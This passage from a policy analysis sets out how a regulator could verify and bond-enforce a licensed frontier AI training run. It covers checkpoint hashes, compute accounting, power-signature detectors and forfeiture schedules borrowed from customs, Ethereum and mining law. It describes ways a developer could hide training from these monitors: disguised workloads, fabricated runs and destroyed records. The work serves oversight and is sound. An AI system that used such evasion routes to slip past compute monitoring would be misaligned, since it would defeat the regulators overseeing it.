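Comparing statistics detected strong tampering with the training updates, but only re-running segments caught fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics. This is convenient for a regulator because the reference model accounted for most of the computation. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, which would mean $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion in the invented case. Nobody appears to have published error rates for either method on a frontier-scale run.

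### Late, corrupted, unreproducible or absent

A licence that simply penalised "missing records" would treat some very different failures alike.

If a licensee files Tuesday's hash on Friday, the filing date proves the breach. The delay matters because the hash is meant to fix the record before anyone has time to alter it. If the hash arrives on Tuesday and only the checkpoint file is late, the regulator loses almost nothing, since the file must still match the hash.

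A corrupted checkpoint file still exists but no longer matches its recorded hash. A single damaged bit is enough to cause a mismatch, so a mismatch isn't evidence of intent. The licensee could load the previous checkpoint and repeat the lost hour of training for about $200,000, but rounding differences would usually stop the new file from matching the old hash, so the regulator would have to accept a near match. Damage confined to the weeks the regulator asked about looks more suspicious than damage scattered across the series, which suggests a failing disk.

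Cases are hardest to judge when a checkpoint file matches its hash but the inspector can't reproduce it. The inspector may have used a different chip or software version, or the checkpoint may be incomplete. *OVIG* (2026), another replay method, has the developer commit to any optimizer state needed to resume training, which removes one innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues report that, in some training experiments, random hardware variation looked small compared with the signs of cheating. Even so, the inspector should repeat the test on the licensee's original hardware, and the regulator should claim on the bond only if the mismatch persists and the licensee can't explain it.

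An absent record, with no file and no hash, is the easiest failure to prove. A server fault is a weak excuse, because the licensee could have kept a second copy of the file, and filing a hash, a short string of characters, once a day is well within its control. The forfeiture schedule can set a different sum for each type of failure.

Even a perfect set of checkpoints accounts only for the run the licensee declared. The licensee could be training a second model on other chips, or on the same chips between checkpoints.

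### Reconciling the compute

The regulator can look for a second model by comparing what the licensee's chips could have done with what the licensee says they did. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. If the declared work uses nearly all the capacity, there isn't room for a large hidden training run.

The regulator would start with purchase records and serial numbers, and check them by counting chips on site. Cloud bills show how many chip-hours the licensee rented, including hours it reserved but never used. Electricity records show roughly when the machines were busy. The declared FLOP figure comes from the licensee's code and logs, and an inspector can check the figure by running parts of the program with software that counts operations.

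The accelerators in the invented case each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so together they could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations over the whole run. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and the licensed total of 10^27 assumes 40% utilisation. Suppose the licensee declares only 8 × 10^26 operations.

The gap is 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's proposed duties. At 40% utilisation it represents 139 million accelerator-hours, or $278 million of compute, so it could be a serious hidden run. But the chips would also have performed 8 × 10^26 operations at 32% utilisation with nothing hidden. Baker and colleagues cite utilisation rates from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and implementation, so 32% is quite believable.

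The gap might even come from a difference in definitions. Training programs often repeat some calculations because that is quicker than storing the results and fetching them later. Engineers distinguish "model FLOP", which count each operation once, from "hardware FLOP", which include the repeats. A licensee that performed 8 × 10^26 distinct operations and repeated a quarter of them would have performed 10^27 in total. If the licence doesn't specify which number to report, either would be correct.

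A gap between expected and declared compute means little unless it exceeds the uncertainty in the expected figure. Let P be the peak capacity, u the expected utilisation, e the uncertainty in u, and D the declared total. The gap is u × P − D and its uncertainty is e × P, so the gap exceeds the uncertainty only when D/P < u − e. Here D/P is 32% and u is 40%, so the regulator needs to know the utilisation to within 8 percentage points.

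An estimate that good would still produce false alarms. The table assumes that honest licensees average 40% utilisation, that results follow a normal distribution, and that the regulator makes ten independent monthly checks.

| Standard deviation of honest utilisation | Chance of 32% or less in one check | Chance of at least one such result in ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.4% | 4% |
| 4 points | 2.3% | 21% |
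| 5 points | 5.5% | 43% |
| 8 points | 15.9% | 82% |

Real errors would probably persist from month to month, so the last column may be too high. Even so, a shortfall in FLOP should lead to further tests, and clearly shouldn't be enough for forfeiture on its own.

An inspector could use the checkpoints to test the licensee's claim of 32% utilisation. Suppose the log shows that each segment between checkpoints took 60 minutes, and the inspector re-runs one on the licensee's own cluster. If it takes 60 minutes again, that supports the claim. If it takes only 48, the chips had 12 spare minutes in every hour, and the licensee needs to explain how it used them. The test should use the whole cluster, since a smaller one may spend less time passing data between chips. An engineer would also have to read the code in case the licensee had made it slow on purpose.

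A trigger could then combine these pieces of evidence. For example, the regulator might claim on the bond if a timed re-run confirms that more than 10% of the chip-hours are unexplained and the licensee can't account for them within 30 days of being asked. Both numbers are illustrative. A regulator would have to set the tolerance from measurements on real clusters of this size.

None of this would find the hidden data centre in the invented case. Its 10,000 accelerators would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in two months, or 2% of the licensed run, far too little to detect given the uncertainty in utilisation. They are also on a different site, so the declared site's records would show no discrepancy. The regulator would have to find them through chip sales, cloud invoices or electricity contracts, or hear about them from someone who worked there. Baker and colleagues point out that large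 AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and that construction workers and suppliers may also know about a secret facility.

Once the regulator finds the building that houses the hardware, it can count the accelerators and compare their serial numbers with the licensee's declaration, so it doesn't need a FLOP estimate. The trigger for unreported hardware should therefore specify a number of chips, with an allowance for spares and broken units.

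### What electricity measurements can add

The regulator can install a power meter outside the licensee's machines, where the licensee's software can't alter the reading. But the meter measures energy, and the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. A small number of energy-intensive operations can therefore draw as much power as a larger number of efficient ones.

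Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record couldn't rule out, as a share of the machine's peak capacity. In the worst case it was 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 of peak capacity. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059.

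The gap in the invented case is 0.08 of peak capacity. If the A100 results carried over, a meter alone would be far too imprecise to settle the question, but a meter combined with the strictest conditions would be just about precise enough.

Researchers have had more success identifying the type of work a chip is doing from its pattern of power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single H200 chip and distinguished training from other computing, including inference (running a finished model), with 97% accuracy. A version of their method designed to resist disguises detected at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried.

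*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips to detect training in a set of 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others. Accuracy was 98.2%, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised cases.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead looked for anything that didn't resemble the declared work. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is impressive for one chip running a model with 168 million parameters. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, and a regulator would combine readings across chips, but the error rate would still need to be much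 lower at that scale.

The system also depends on a good reference recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised the alarm during 99.97% of the declared idle time. That failure is at least obvious, but if the operator ran training while the regulator was making the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training later.

A meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of training, which repeats roughly once a second as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best disguise tested, a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small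 training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result. If the same were true of frontier models, the extra compute would greatly reduce the gain from cheating.

All the power data in that study was simulated. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. If a regulator repeated the one-day test throughout a 289-day run and the errors were independent, an honest licensee would have about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm.

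A licensee with permission to train can do so openly on its main cluster, so these detectors wouldn't reveal a second training job there. They would be more useful on chips it has declared as idle or as serving customers.

### What counts as compute

In some disputes, both sides would agree on what every chip did but disagree about whether the licensee exceeded its limit.

Failed runs are the simplest example. If a fault on day 100 forces the licensee to restart from a checkpoint saved three days earlier, the discarded work has used about 10^25 operations. Those operations don't directly make the final model more capable, but if licensees didn't have to account for failed runs, they could describe a separate experiment as one.

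Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training text for the new model. Using the common estimate of two operations per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10^24 operations, only 0.4% of 10^27. If the licensee generates 20 drafts for each one it keeps, the total rises to 8 × 10^25, or 8%. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could hide computation by bringing in its results as outside data, and suggests recording a hash of that data in the compute log. It also warns that a developer could declare one large run as several unrelated ones.

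In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them. Generating the attempts can take more computation than updating the weights. If the updates take 10^26 operations and the attempts take four times as many, a licensee that counts only the updates will declare 10^26 of the 5 × 10^26 operations its chips performed.

This kind of training is also harder to audit. The data doesn't exist beforehand, so the licensee can't commit to it at the start, as Shavit recognised. The licensee could instead file a hash of each batch of attempts before training on it. That would establish the order of events, but the regulator would still need to check that the model produced those attempts.

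Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 10^27 operations and training each of five students took another 2 × 10^25. If an auditor adds the teacher's operations to each student's total, the five totals sum to 5.1 × 10^27, although the chips performed only 1.1 × 10^27. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, so that an auditor can trace and add up all the computation behind a model, but acknowledges that avoiding double counting requires detailed tracking.

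Keeping two totals would prevent many of these arguments. The first would record every chip-hour, including failed runs, experiments, serving customers and idle time, and the regulator would use it to look for undeclared compute. The second would count the operations that contributed to a particular model, under rules set in the licence, and would determine whether the model stayed within its limit. Generated data and reinforcement-learning attempts should probably count towards the model's total, while a teacher model's original training could appear as a note so that nobody counts it more than once.

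### False alarms and fault

The licence could impose strict liability for a breach, or it could also require proof that the licensee acted deliberately or carelessly. Strict liability is cheaper to enforce and doesn't reward a licensee for keeping its managers ignorant, but it makes honest companies pay for accidents.

Suppose the earlier chances of losing the bond, 50% for a cheat and 10% for an honest licensee, apply under strict liability. A fault rule might reduce these to 42% and 2%. The difference is 40 percentage points under both rules, so they deter equally well, but the fault rule cuts the honest licensee's expected loss from $50 million to $10 million. But if fault were so hard to prove that the cheat's chance fell to 25%, the bond would no longer deter a violation worth $200 million.

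Strict liability makes sense for events that a licensee can easily prevent and a regulator can easily prove: unfiled hashes, unreported chips above the allowance, and refused inspections. The licence could make exceptions for listed emergencies. Unreproducible segments and gaps in the compute ledger need more evidence than a failed test, because they can have innocent causes. New software can change the outcome of a re-run, a badly set clock can put an hour of work in the wrong place in the ledger, and an honest but inefficient developer can fall short of the regulator's estimate of utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such developers improve their efficiency.

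For ambiguous findings, they describe escalating responses. The verifier could ask for clarification, then inspect the suspicious area more closely, then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could require the developer to switch off its clusters during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a developer can't avoid a penalty for a large breach by splitting it into many doubtful ones. Partial penalties would be difficult to enforce through a bond, since a surety promises to pay for an actual breach, not a possible one. A licence could get a similar result by making it a breach to leave a specified number of anomalies unexplained.

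### Checking a model without exposing it

Re-running a segment requires the weights, the code and the training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Hashes help because the regulator can use them as proof of what the licensee saved without holding the files.

For the re-run, Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would load its files there, the software would confirm that they matched the hashes, and the verifier would learn only whether the files passed. Scher and Thiergart consider such shared infrastructure difficult to achieve, though they were thinking of rival governments. A regulator and a company under the same legal system could start with something simpler, such as a locked room at the licensee's site with inspectors present.

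A pass-or-fail result would not be enough for a claim, since a licensee about to lose $500 million and its surety will both want to know exactly what failed. The licence could let an independent expert repeat the test in the same room while the licensee's engineers watch. The expert could then report the size and likely cause of the mismatch without taking the weights out of the room.

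## How much is forfeited, and when the rest is returned

Once the regulator has proved a breach, it has to decide how much of the $500 million to take. Taking all of it for every breach would be simple, but a licensee that had broken one condition would have no financial reason to comply with the others.

### Why the forfeiture should rise in steps

The economist George Stigler made this point about punishment in general in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. The extra discouragement from committing the worse offence, which economists call marginal deterrence, depends on the gap between the two penalties, so raising both to the maximum removes it.

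If the licensee in the invented case files a record late and expects to forfeit $500 million for it, it could lose nothing more by opening an undeclared data centre the next day. Likewise, if a licensee would forfeit as much for one month of hidden training as for six, it has no reason to stop after the first month.

A stepped forfeiture schedule has to start with small amounts, because the bond is finite and the regulator must reserve most of it for the worst breaches. Small forfeitures deter only breaches that bring little gain or that the regulator is almost certain to notice, which describes late filings fairly well.

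### A schedule for the invented licence

All the amounts and periods in this schedule are assumptions.

| Breach | Time to correct it | Forfeiture for a first breach |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint file late, hash filed on time | 10 days | Nothing if corrected, then $100,000 a day |
| Daily hash filed late | None | $1 million plus $250,000 a day; after 10 days it counts as absent |
| Checkpoint corrupted or impossible to reproduce, without a good explanation | 30 days | $10 million |
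| Unreported chips above the allowance, with no sign of training on them | 14 days | $25 million if corrected, otherwise $100 million |
| Checkpoints absent, with neither files nor hashes | 5 days to produce backups | $50 million per incident |
| Inspectors refused entry | 24 hours | $500 million |
| Concealed training run | None | $300 million plus $50 million for each full month it lasted, up to $500 million |

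With a 50% chance of detection, each further month of hidden training adds $25 million to the licensee's expected loss. That gives the licensee some reason to stop, until the forfeiture reaches the full bond in the fourth month. After that, only sanctions outside the bond can make continuing more expensive than stopping.

Two months of hidden training would cost the licensee $400 million. That would deter the ordinary $200 million violation only if the licensee also had to delete whatever it trained on the hidden chips. If it could keep the model, the regulator would need the full $500 million, as the earlier deterrence calculation showed.

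A cure period makes sense where a late correction gives the regulator everything it would have had on time. That is true of a late checkpoint file whose hash is already on record, but not of a late hash. When US customs demands entry records, importers have 30 days to produce them and can ask for more time, according to *Recordkeeping* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A concealed run should have no cure period, because a licensee could otherwise keep it going until an inspector found it and only then correct it.

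The forfeiture could be twice as large for a second breach and four times as large for a third, up to the full bond. A licensee that filed three hashes, each two days late, would then forfeit $1.5 million for the first, $3 million for the second and $6 million for the third. Without a multiplier, a rich licensee might treat the forfeiture as a fee for filing late.

The licensee should also have to restore the bond to $500 million within, say, 15 days of a forfeiture, and stop training if it doesn't. Otherwise a licensee that had lost $450 million would have only $50 million left at stake for the rest of the run. The top-up costs less than it may appear, because the licensee gets the new money back if it then complies with the licence.

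### How US customs reduces its claims

US customs has used a stepped schedule for decades. When an importer breaks a condition of its bond, customs claims liquidated damages, a sum the bond fixes in advance. If the importer fails to return restricted goods on demand, the opening claim is frequently as much as three times their value, according to Great Lakes Customs Law's *Customs Bonds and Liquidated Damages Explained*. The importer can then petition for a reduction.

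In 1988 Congress told the Treasury to publish guidelines for these reductions, so that different officers would treat similar cases alike. The version in the U.S. Customs Service's *Amendments to Customs Bond Cancellation Standards* (1994) includes a detailed scale for temporary imports, which enter without duty because the importer promises to export or destroy them. The claim is usually double the duty. For a machine that would owe $50,000 in duty, the claim would be $100,000, and the scale would work like this:

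| What happened to the machine | What the importer pays |
|---|---|
| It left on time, but customs heard about it late | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| It left after the bond period | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| It left without the examination that customs had ordered | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| The importer sold it, but it left within the bond period | $50,000 |
| The importer sold it, and it left after the bond period | $75,000 |
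| It stayed in the country, or the importer can't prove that it left | $100,000 |

Importers pay the least when the machine left the country as promised and only the paperwork or timing was wrong. Within each range, officers can charge more if the importer was careless, uncooperative or a frequent offender, and less if it acted quickly to fix the problem. If an accidental fire destroys the goods, the importer pays only a processing fee of at least $100.

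Late payment of duty incurs a charge of $100 plus 0.1% of the unpaid duty for each day. The guidelines also cover single mistakes that cause many breaches. A broker that files one late statement covering hundreds of shipments could face a $100 charge on each, so customs can instead take a single base charge of $500, plus the interest. An AI licence needs a similar rule. If one faulty storage server corrupts 400 checkpoints, the regulator should treat that as one incident, because the repeat multiplier would otherwise use up the whole bond.

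Under eCFR's *Claims for Liquidated Damages; Penalties Secured by Bonds*, an importer normally has 60 days to pay a reduced claim or petition again. If the importer does neither, the claim returns to the full amount. A development licence could usefully copy this rule to discourage licensees from accepting a reduction and then delaying payment.

Copying the customs practice of opening with a huge claim and letting an official reduce it would be less wise. That practice is tolerable when the final payment is $5,000. But if an official can choose between taking $500 million and $5 million, the licensee has a strong reason to lobby, and honest companies can't predict what a mistake will cost them. Fixed forfeiture amounts with narrow exceptions seem safer.

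### When losing a record is cheaper than producing it

The schedule above gives a licensee that conceals a training run a reason to destroy the evidence. Suppose the licensee paused its declared training for part of every week over several months and used the chips to train a second model. The checkpoints would reveal this, and the licensee would forfeit $500 million for the concealed run. If it destroyed the checkpoints, it would forfeit only $50 million for the missing record.

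Let r be the chance that the regulator would discover the concealed run from the checkpoints. Keeping them has an expected cost of r × $500 million, which exceeds the $50 million cost of destroying them whenever r is above 10%. Better auditing raises r and so strengthens the incentive to destroy the checkpoints. If r is 50%, the licensee saves $200 million on average by destroying them.

Customs law has a similar problem with its penalties for missing records, which are separate from the bond. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an importer that wilfully fails to keep or produce an entry record faces a penalty of up to $100,000 or 75% of the value of the goods, whichever is less. If the failure was negligent, the limits are $10,000 and 40%, according to Great Lakes Customs Law's *Recordkeeping Penalties Under 19 USC 1509*. For a $1 million shipment, the penalty can't exceed $100,000,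 so an importer whose records would expose $300,000 in unpaid duty could save money by not producing them, unless customs proved the debt in some other way.

A regulator could ask the judge to draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the missing record would have hurt the party that lost it, but the judge may decline. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, US federal courts allow this inference for lost electronic records only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. If r is 50%, destroying the records leaves the licensee better off unless the chance of an adverse inference is at least 44%. A licensee with good lawyers and a plausible story about a failed disk might decide to take that risk.

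A rebuttable presumption would be stronger. The licence would treat a missing checkpoint as evidence of a concealed run unless the licensee proved otherwise. The customs scale for temporary imports works this way, since an importer who lacks satisfactory proof of export pays as if the goods had stayed in the country.

An innocent licensee could often rebut the presumption. If one hourly checkpoint is missing, an inspector can start from the previous one, repeat two hours of training for about $400,000 and see whether the result is close to the next surviving checkpoint. How long the re-run took would also show whether the chips had hours to spare. Re-running a missing week would cost $34 million, still much less than $500 million, but small rounding differences would build up over 168 hours and probably make a match less convincing. The licensee would then have to rely on power readings,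 storage logs and witnesses.

The regulator could avoid disputes over proof by charging $500 million for any missing checkpoint, so that no licensee would gain by destroying one. But honest companies would then forfeit $500 million for an accidental loss. Stigler's problem would also return, because a licensee that had lost one checkpoint would have no financial reason to preserve the others.

Suppose 1% of honest licensees lose some checkpoints by accident. With equal forfeiture, the expected loss is $5 million per honest licence. With a presumption that nine in ten of them can rebut, so that they pay only the ordinary $50 million, it is about $950,000. A presumption therefore looks like the best of these remedies, provided the licence specifies what evidence would rebut it. The schedule charges $500 million for refusing an inspection for the same reason. If the charge were lower, a licensee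 could refuse the inspection and forfeit less than it would if caught.

### Reductions for reporting a breach

A licensee that discovers or regrets a breach will usually keep quiet if the penalty for confessing is the same as for being caught. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), showed that the state can encourage confession without weakening deterrence by charging offenders who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they would face on average if they stayed silent. The state also spends less on finding offenders, because some report themselves.

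The scheduled forfeiture for a two-month concealed run is $400 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected forfeiture is $200 million, so a charge just below $200 million for self-reporting seems low enough to persuade the licensee to report the run.

But the licensee also has to delete the hidden model, which makes reporting less attractive. If it stays silent, it has a 50% chance of keeping a model worth $200 million, so reporting gives up $100 million on average. The charge for reporting would therefore have to be below $100 million, a quarter of the scheduled sum. The licensee would still lose money by cheating and then confessing, so the discount wouldn't tempt it to cheat.

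The discount for confessing a breach should be larger when the breach is harder to find. A late hash needs no discount, since the regulator will notice it anyway. The discount should also end as soon as the regulator opens an inquiry into the breach. Otherwise, a licensee would wait for an inquiry before confessing.

To encourage bonded carriers to report their own breaches, the U.S. Customs Service's 1994 guidelines let them pay as little as $25 per shipment for a breach they report, while the ordinary ranges start at $50 or $100. These carriers move goods that have not yet cleared customs, and many of their breaches are discovered only because they disclose them. The Service gave no figures on whether more carriers came forward as a result.

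### Making the loss grow with the number of failures

The schedule charges $50 million for an incident of missing checkpoints, whether the gap lasts an hour or three weeks. Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH), has a formula that better accounts for the scale of a violation. Participants called validators deposit at least 32 ETH and vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. A validator that signs two contradictory votes loses part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. The two signed votes are evidence of what the validator did, so nobody has to argue about it.

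The initial penalty is tiny. *Electra*, Ethereum's specification for its 2025 upgrade, sets it at 1/4,096 of the validator's effective balance, the part of its deposit that counts towards voting. This is about 0.008 ETH on 32 ETH, and 0.5 ETH on the new maximum balance of 2,048 ETH. The validator also has to leave the network. Before the upgrade, a validator with 32 ETH lost about 1 ETH, according to *Slashing on Ethereum*, a guide by the data provider Rated. At that rate, a validator with 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH for a single mistake.

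A correlation penalty follows about 18 days later, as *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* describes. The formula in eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook, is

penalty = min(B, 3 × S × B / T),

where B is the validator's effective balance, S the total balance of the validators slashed within a 36-day window, and T the total balance of all active validators. Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* reports that the multiplier of 3 stayed the same after Electra.

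| Share of all deposits slashed in the window | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator in about a million | 0.00009 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

The eth2book explains the sliding scale by noting that an isolated fault poses little threat to the chain and is often an accident, while a mass failure may be an attempt to rewrite the record.

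A licence could apply the same formula within one company, replacing S/T with the share of missing checkpoints. A 36-day window contains 864 hourly checkpoints. Losing one would cost about $1.7 million, losing nine would cost about $16 million, and losing a third would cost the whole bond. This seems fairer than a flat $50 million because the length of a gap limits how much training it can conceal. One missing hour could conceal only about 1.4 × 10^23 operations on the main cluster, while 12 missing days could conceal about 4 × 10^25. The formula would still need an added presumption, since a short gap could conceal something other than a second run, such as training on data that the licence prohibits.

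Applying Ethereum's formula across companies would be a mistake. If four licensees lose checkpoints in the same week, they probably installed the same faulty software update, which is a reason to suspect each of them less. Ethereum's initial penalty of 1/4,096 would also be too small, at about $122,000 on a $500 million bond. Ethereum can be lenient because one validator in a million can't do much damage alone, but a single licensee with a hidden training run could.

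### Whether the bond should grow or shrink during the run

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is one of the few regulators to have tried both, through its satellite bonds. It requires the bonds because a company can apply for valuable radio spectrum and then hold the licence without building anything. If the company gives up the licence or misses its deadlines, it forfeits the bond to the Treasury.

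The original satellite bond shrank as the operator met milestones. The 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations required a bond of $5 million from operators of non-geostationary satellites, which move across the sky, and $3 million from operators of geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. Each milestone reduced the bond by $1 million for non-geostationary operators and $750,000 for geostationary ones. The milestones included signing a construction contract, completing the design review, starting to build, and launching.

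In 2015 the FCC abolished the intermediate milestones and replaced the shrinking bond with a growing one. The reason, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Further Streamlines Satellite Licensing Rules*, was to give companies an incentive to surrender their licences early if their plans changed. For a non-geostationary system, the formula in eCFR's *Surety bonds* is

A = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D/2192,

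where A is the amount due and D is the number of days between the grant of the licence and its surrender, up to 2,192 days, or six years. A company that gives up on the day it receives the licence owes $1 million. After 1,096 days it owes $3 million, and after six years $5 million. The geostationary version rises from $1 million to $3 million over five years. The FCC releases the bond once the company meets its deployment milestone.

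The FCC changed direction again in July 2026. Under the new Part 100 rules, in the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the bond starts at $10 million and falls as the company launches satellites:

B = $10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × D/(0.9 × A).

Here B is the bond, D is the number of satellites deployed and A is the number authorised. A company authorised to deploy 1,000 satellites has a $5 million bond after it has deployed 450 and none after it has deployed 900.

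The FCC concluded from experience with the growing bond that the rising amount hadn't been very effective at persuading companies to give up speculative licences, and that the small initial sum had made such licences easier to apply for. Its order doesn't measure either effect. The FCC also rejected several other designs. TechFreedom, a think tank, wanted the bond halved once 10% of the satellites were in orbit and reduced to zero at 50%, partly because a company may struggle to raise money before it can offer a minimum service. The FCC accepted that several formulas would be reasonable but preferred a simple one.

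The new rules also require far fewer bonds, because only non-geostationary systems that opt into a processing round need one. In a processing round, the FCC considers applications from the same period together and gives those systems priority over later ones. Companies outside the rounds don't get that priority, so they have less opportunity to hoard spectrum. Small operators also told the FCC that bonds could threaten their finances. SES, a satellite company, objected that without a bond, missing a geostationary milestone would carry little penalty. Existing licensees remain under their old obligations until Part 100 takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026), a law firm's summary.

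A shrinking bond suits satellite licences because launching satellites is what the licensee promised to do. But an extra day of training doesn't show that an AI developer has obeyed its licence. If the $500 million bond shrank evenly over the 289-day run, only $50 million would remain on day 260, when the model is nearly finished and probably at its most capable.

A bond that grew during training would match the danger more closely. The licensee might post $100 million at the start and add to it steadily until it reached $500 million, for an average of $300 million. At the earlier carrying cost of 8% a year, this would save about $13 million over the run, less than 1% of the compute bill. A constant bond still seems worth the extra cost, because with a growing one the regulator would have to rely on the licensee to find new security in the middle of training, when it might be short of cash.

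### Returning the bond in stages

A regulator can return part of a bond before the last obligation ends. US coal-mine operators have to restore the land they mine, and the U.S. Code's *Release of performance bonds or deposits* lets the regulator return 60% of the bond for an area once the operator has filled the pit, reshaped the ground and controlled the drainage.

North Dakota returns the money more slowly. *North Dakota's Bond Release Verification Requirements* (Welch, 2021) explains that the state can return 40% after that work and another 20% after the operator spreads the topsoil and subsoil. It can return more once plants are established, but it has to keep enough to pay someone else to replant and manage the land during a 10-year responsibility period. The operator of a mine with a $10 million bond would get back $4 million, then $2 million, then possibly part of the remaining $4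 million once plants were established, and the rest after it had met all its obligations. The long final stage makes sense because one summer's growth doesn't show whether the vegetation will last.

Even stages that seem clear need careful definitions. In 1985, Indiana's director of reclamation asked the federal mining office what an operator had to complete to earn the 60% release for "filling and grading", according to OSMRE's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1985). An AI licence that returns part of a bond for "completing the audit of a training run" would certainly need to define that stage too.

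Coal bonds pay for unfinished work, so it is reasonable to reduce them as the operator finishes it. After an AI training run, the bond is needed mainly because the regulator may still discover a past breach. Returning the money too early therefore weakens deterrence from the start, because a licensee deciding whether to cheat can look up the release dates.

Suppose the regulator returns 60% of the $500 million AI bond, or $300 million, after its first audit and keeps the other $200 million for two more years. A licensee that has concealed a training run would, if caught, forfeit all of the bond the regulator still holds. It has a 30% chance of being caught before the audit ends and a further 20% chance during the next two years. Its expected loss is 0.3 × $500 million + 0.2 × $200 million, or $190 million, slightly less than the $200 million it gains if it can keep the model. If the regulator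 had held the whole bond for the full period, the expected loss would have been $250 million.

Holding the extra $300 million for two years would cost the licensee $48 million if it posted cash, or $6 million to $18 million if it used a surety at the premiums assumed earlier. The licensee could instead get its money back early and promise to repay it if a breach came to light. That promise would be a form of self-bond, and coal regulators' experience with self-bonds has been discouraging.

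### What could end an AI bond

A model's weights can still cause harm after training ends, whereas a restored mine eventually needs no more attention. The licensee can store, copy and use the weights for years, and a thief could take them at any point.

A regulator can watch a company erase a disk but can't prove that no other copy of the weights exists, especially after a run that produced nearly 7,000 checkpoints. Deletion therefore can't reliably mark the end of the obligation. Returning the bond only after deletion would also push companies to destroy useful models, and perhaps the evidence along with them.

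Mining law has a better precedent in its rules for polluted water, which can need cleaning long after mining stops. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) can release up to 60% of the guarantee for part of a hard-rock mine after the operator completes the main restoration work. The BLM's rule on reducing financial guarantees, in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes any separate fund for long-term water treatment or site maintenance from that calculation. The operator can therefore recover money for finished work while the money for a remaining hazard stays in place.

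An AI licence could separate the two duties in the same way. The $500 million bond would cover conduct during the training run and end on a fixed date after the final audit. A smaller bond would cover the security of the weights, and the licensee would renew that bond every year for as long as it kept the weights. The smaller bond could end if the licensee lawfully published the weights, or if the regulator decided that freely available models had become equally capable.

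The return date for the training bond has to leave enough time for hidden data centres to be discovered, but sureties and honest licensees will want a firm limit. The record-keeping period provides one. Importers generally have to keep entry records for five years, and a development licence might require the same for hashes, logs and selected checkpoints. After that, the licensee could lawfully delete files that might clear it, so a regulator still holding the bond could no longer fairly presume anything from a missing record.

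## How large the bond should be

The hypothetical licensee's $500 million bond is just enough to deter an ordinary violation worth $200 million. A regulator writing a real licence would need its own figure, which it could base on the harm a breach might cause, the cost of repairing that harm, the licensee's gain from cheating, or what the licensee can afford to post. These approaches produce figures from a few million dollars to several billion.

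### Four ways to set the amount

Economists often start from expected harm. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that skipping a precaution raises the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 2%, which adds $100 million to the expected harm. Suppose also that skipping it raises the licensee's chance of losing its bond by 40 percentage points. A bond of $250 million would then make the licensee's extra expected loss equal to the extra expected harm, since 0.4 × $250 million is $100 million.

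A licensee that could gain $200 million by skipping the precaution would still skip it. Some economists would accept this because the gain is larger than the harm, but that reasoning is weak for AI developers, since much of the gain may be a lead over a competitor, which makes one company richer at another's expense. The calculation also needs numbers nobody has. The bond rises to $2.5 billion if the accident could cost $100 billion, or falls to $25 million if the precaution changes the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

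Mining regulators usually set the bond at the cost of repair, meaning what a contractor would charge to fill the pit and replant the land. This measure doesn't suit AI training, because deleting a forbidden model costs almost nothing and no contractor can recover weights that have already been copied. The regulator can instead estimate the cost of restoring missing information, such as $4 million to investigate a hidden data centre or $34 million to re-run a missing week of training. But a $4 million bond would hardly worry a company that spends $4.8 million a day on compute.

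The gain from cheating is the only basis for sizing the bond that directly addresses the licensee's decision whether to cheat. It gives the earlier figures of $500 million in the ordinary case and $5 billion in a race, but the regulator can't observe the gain directly.

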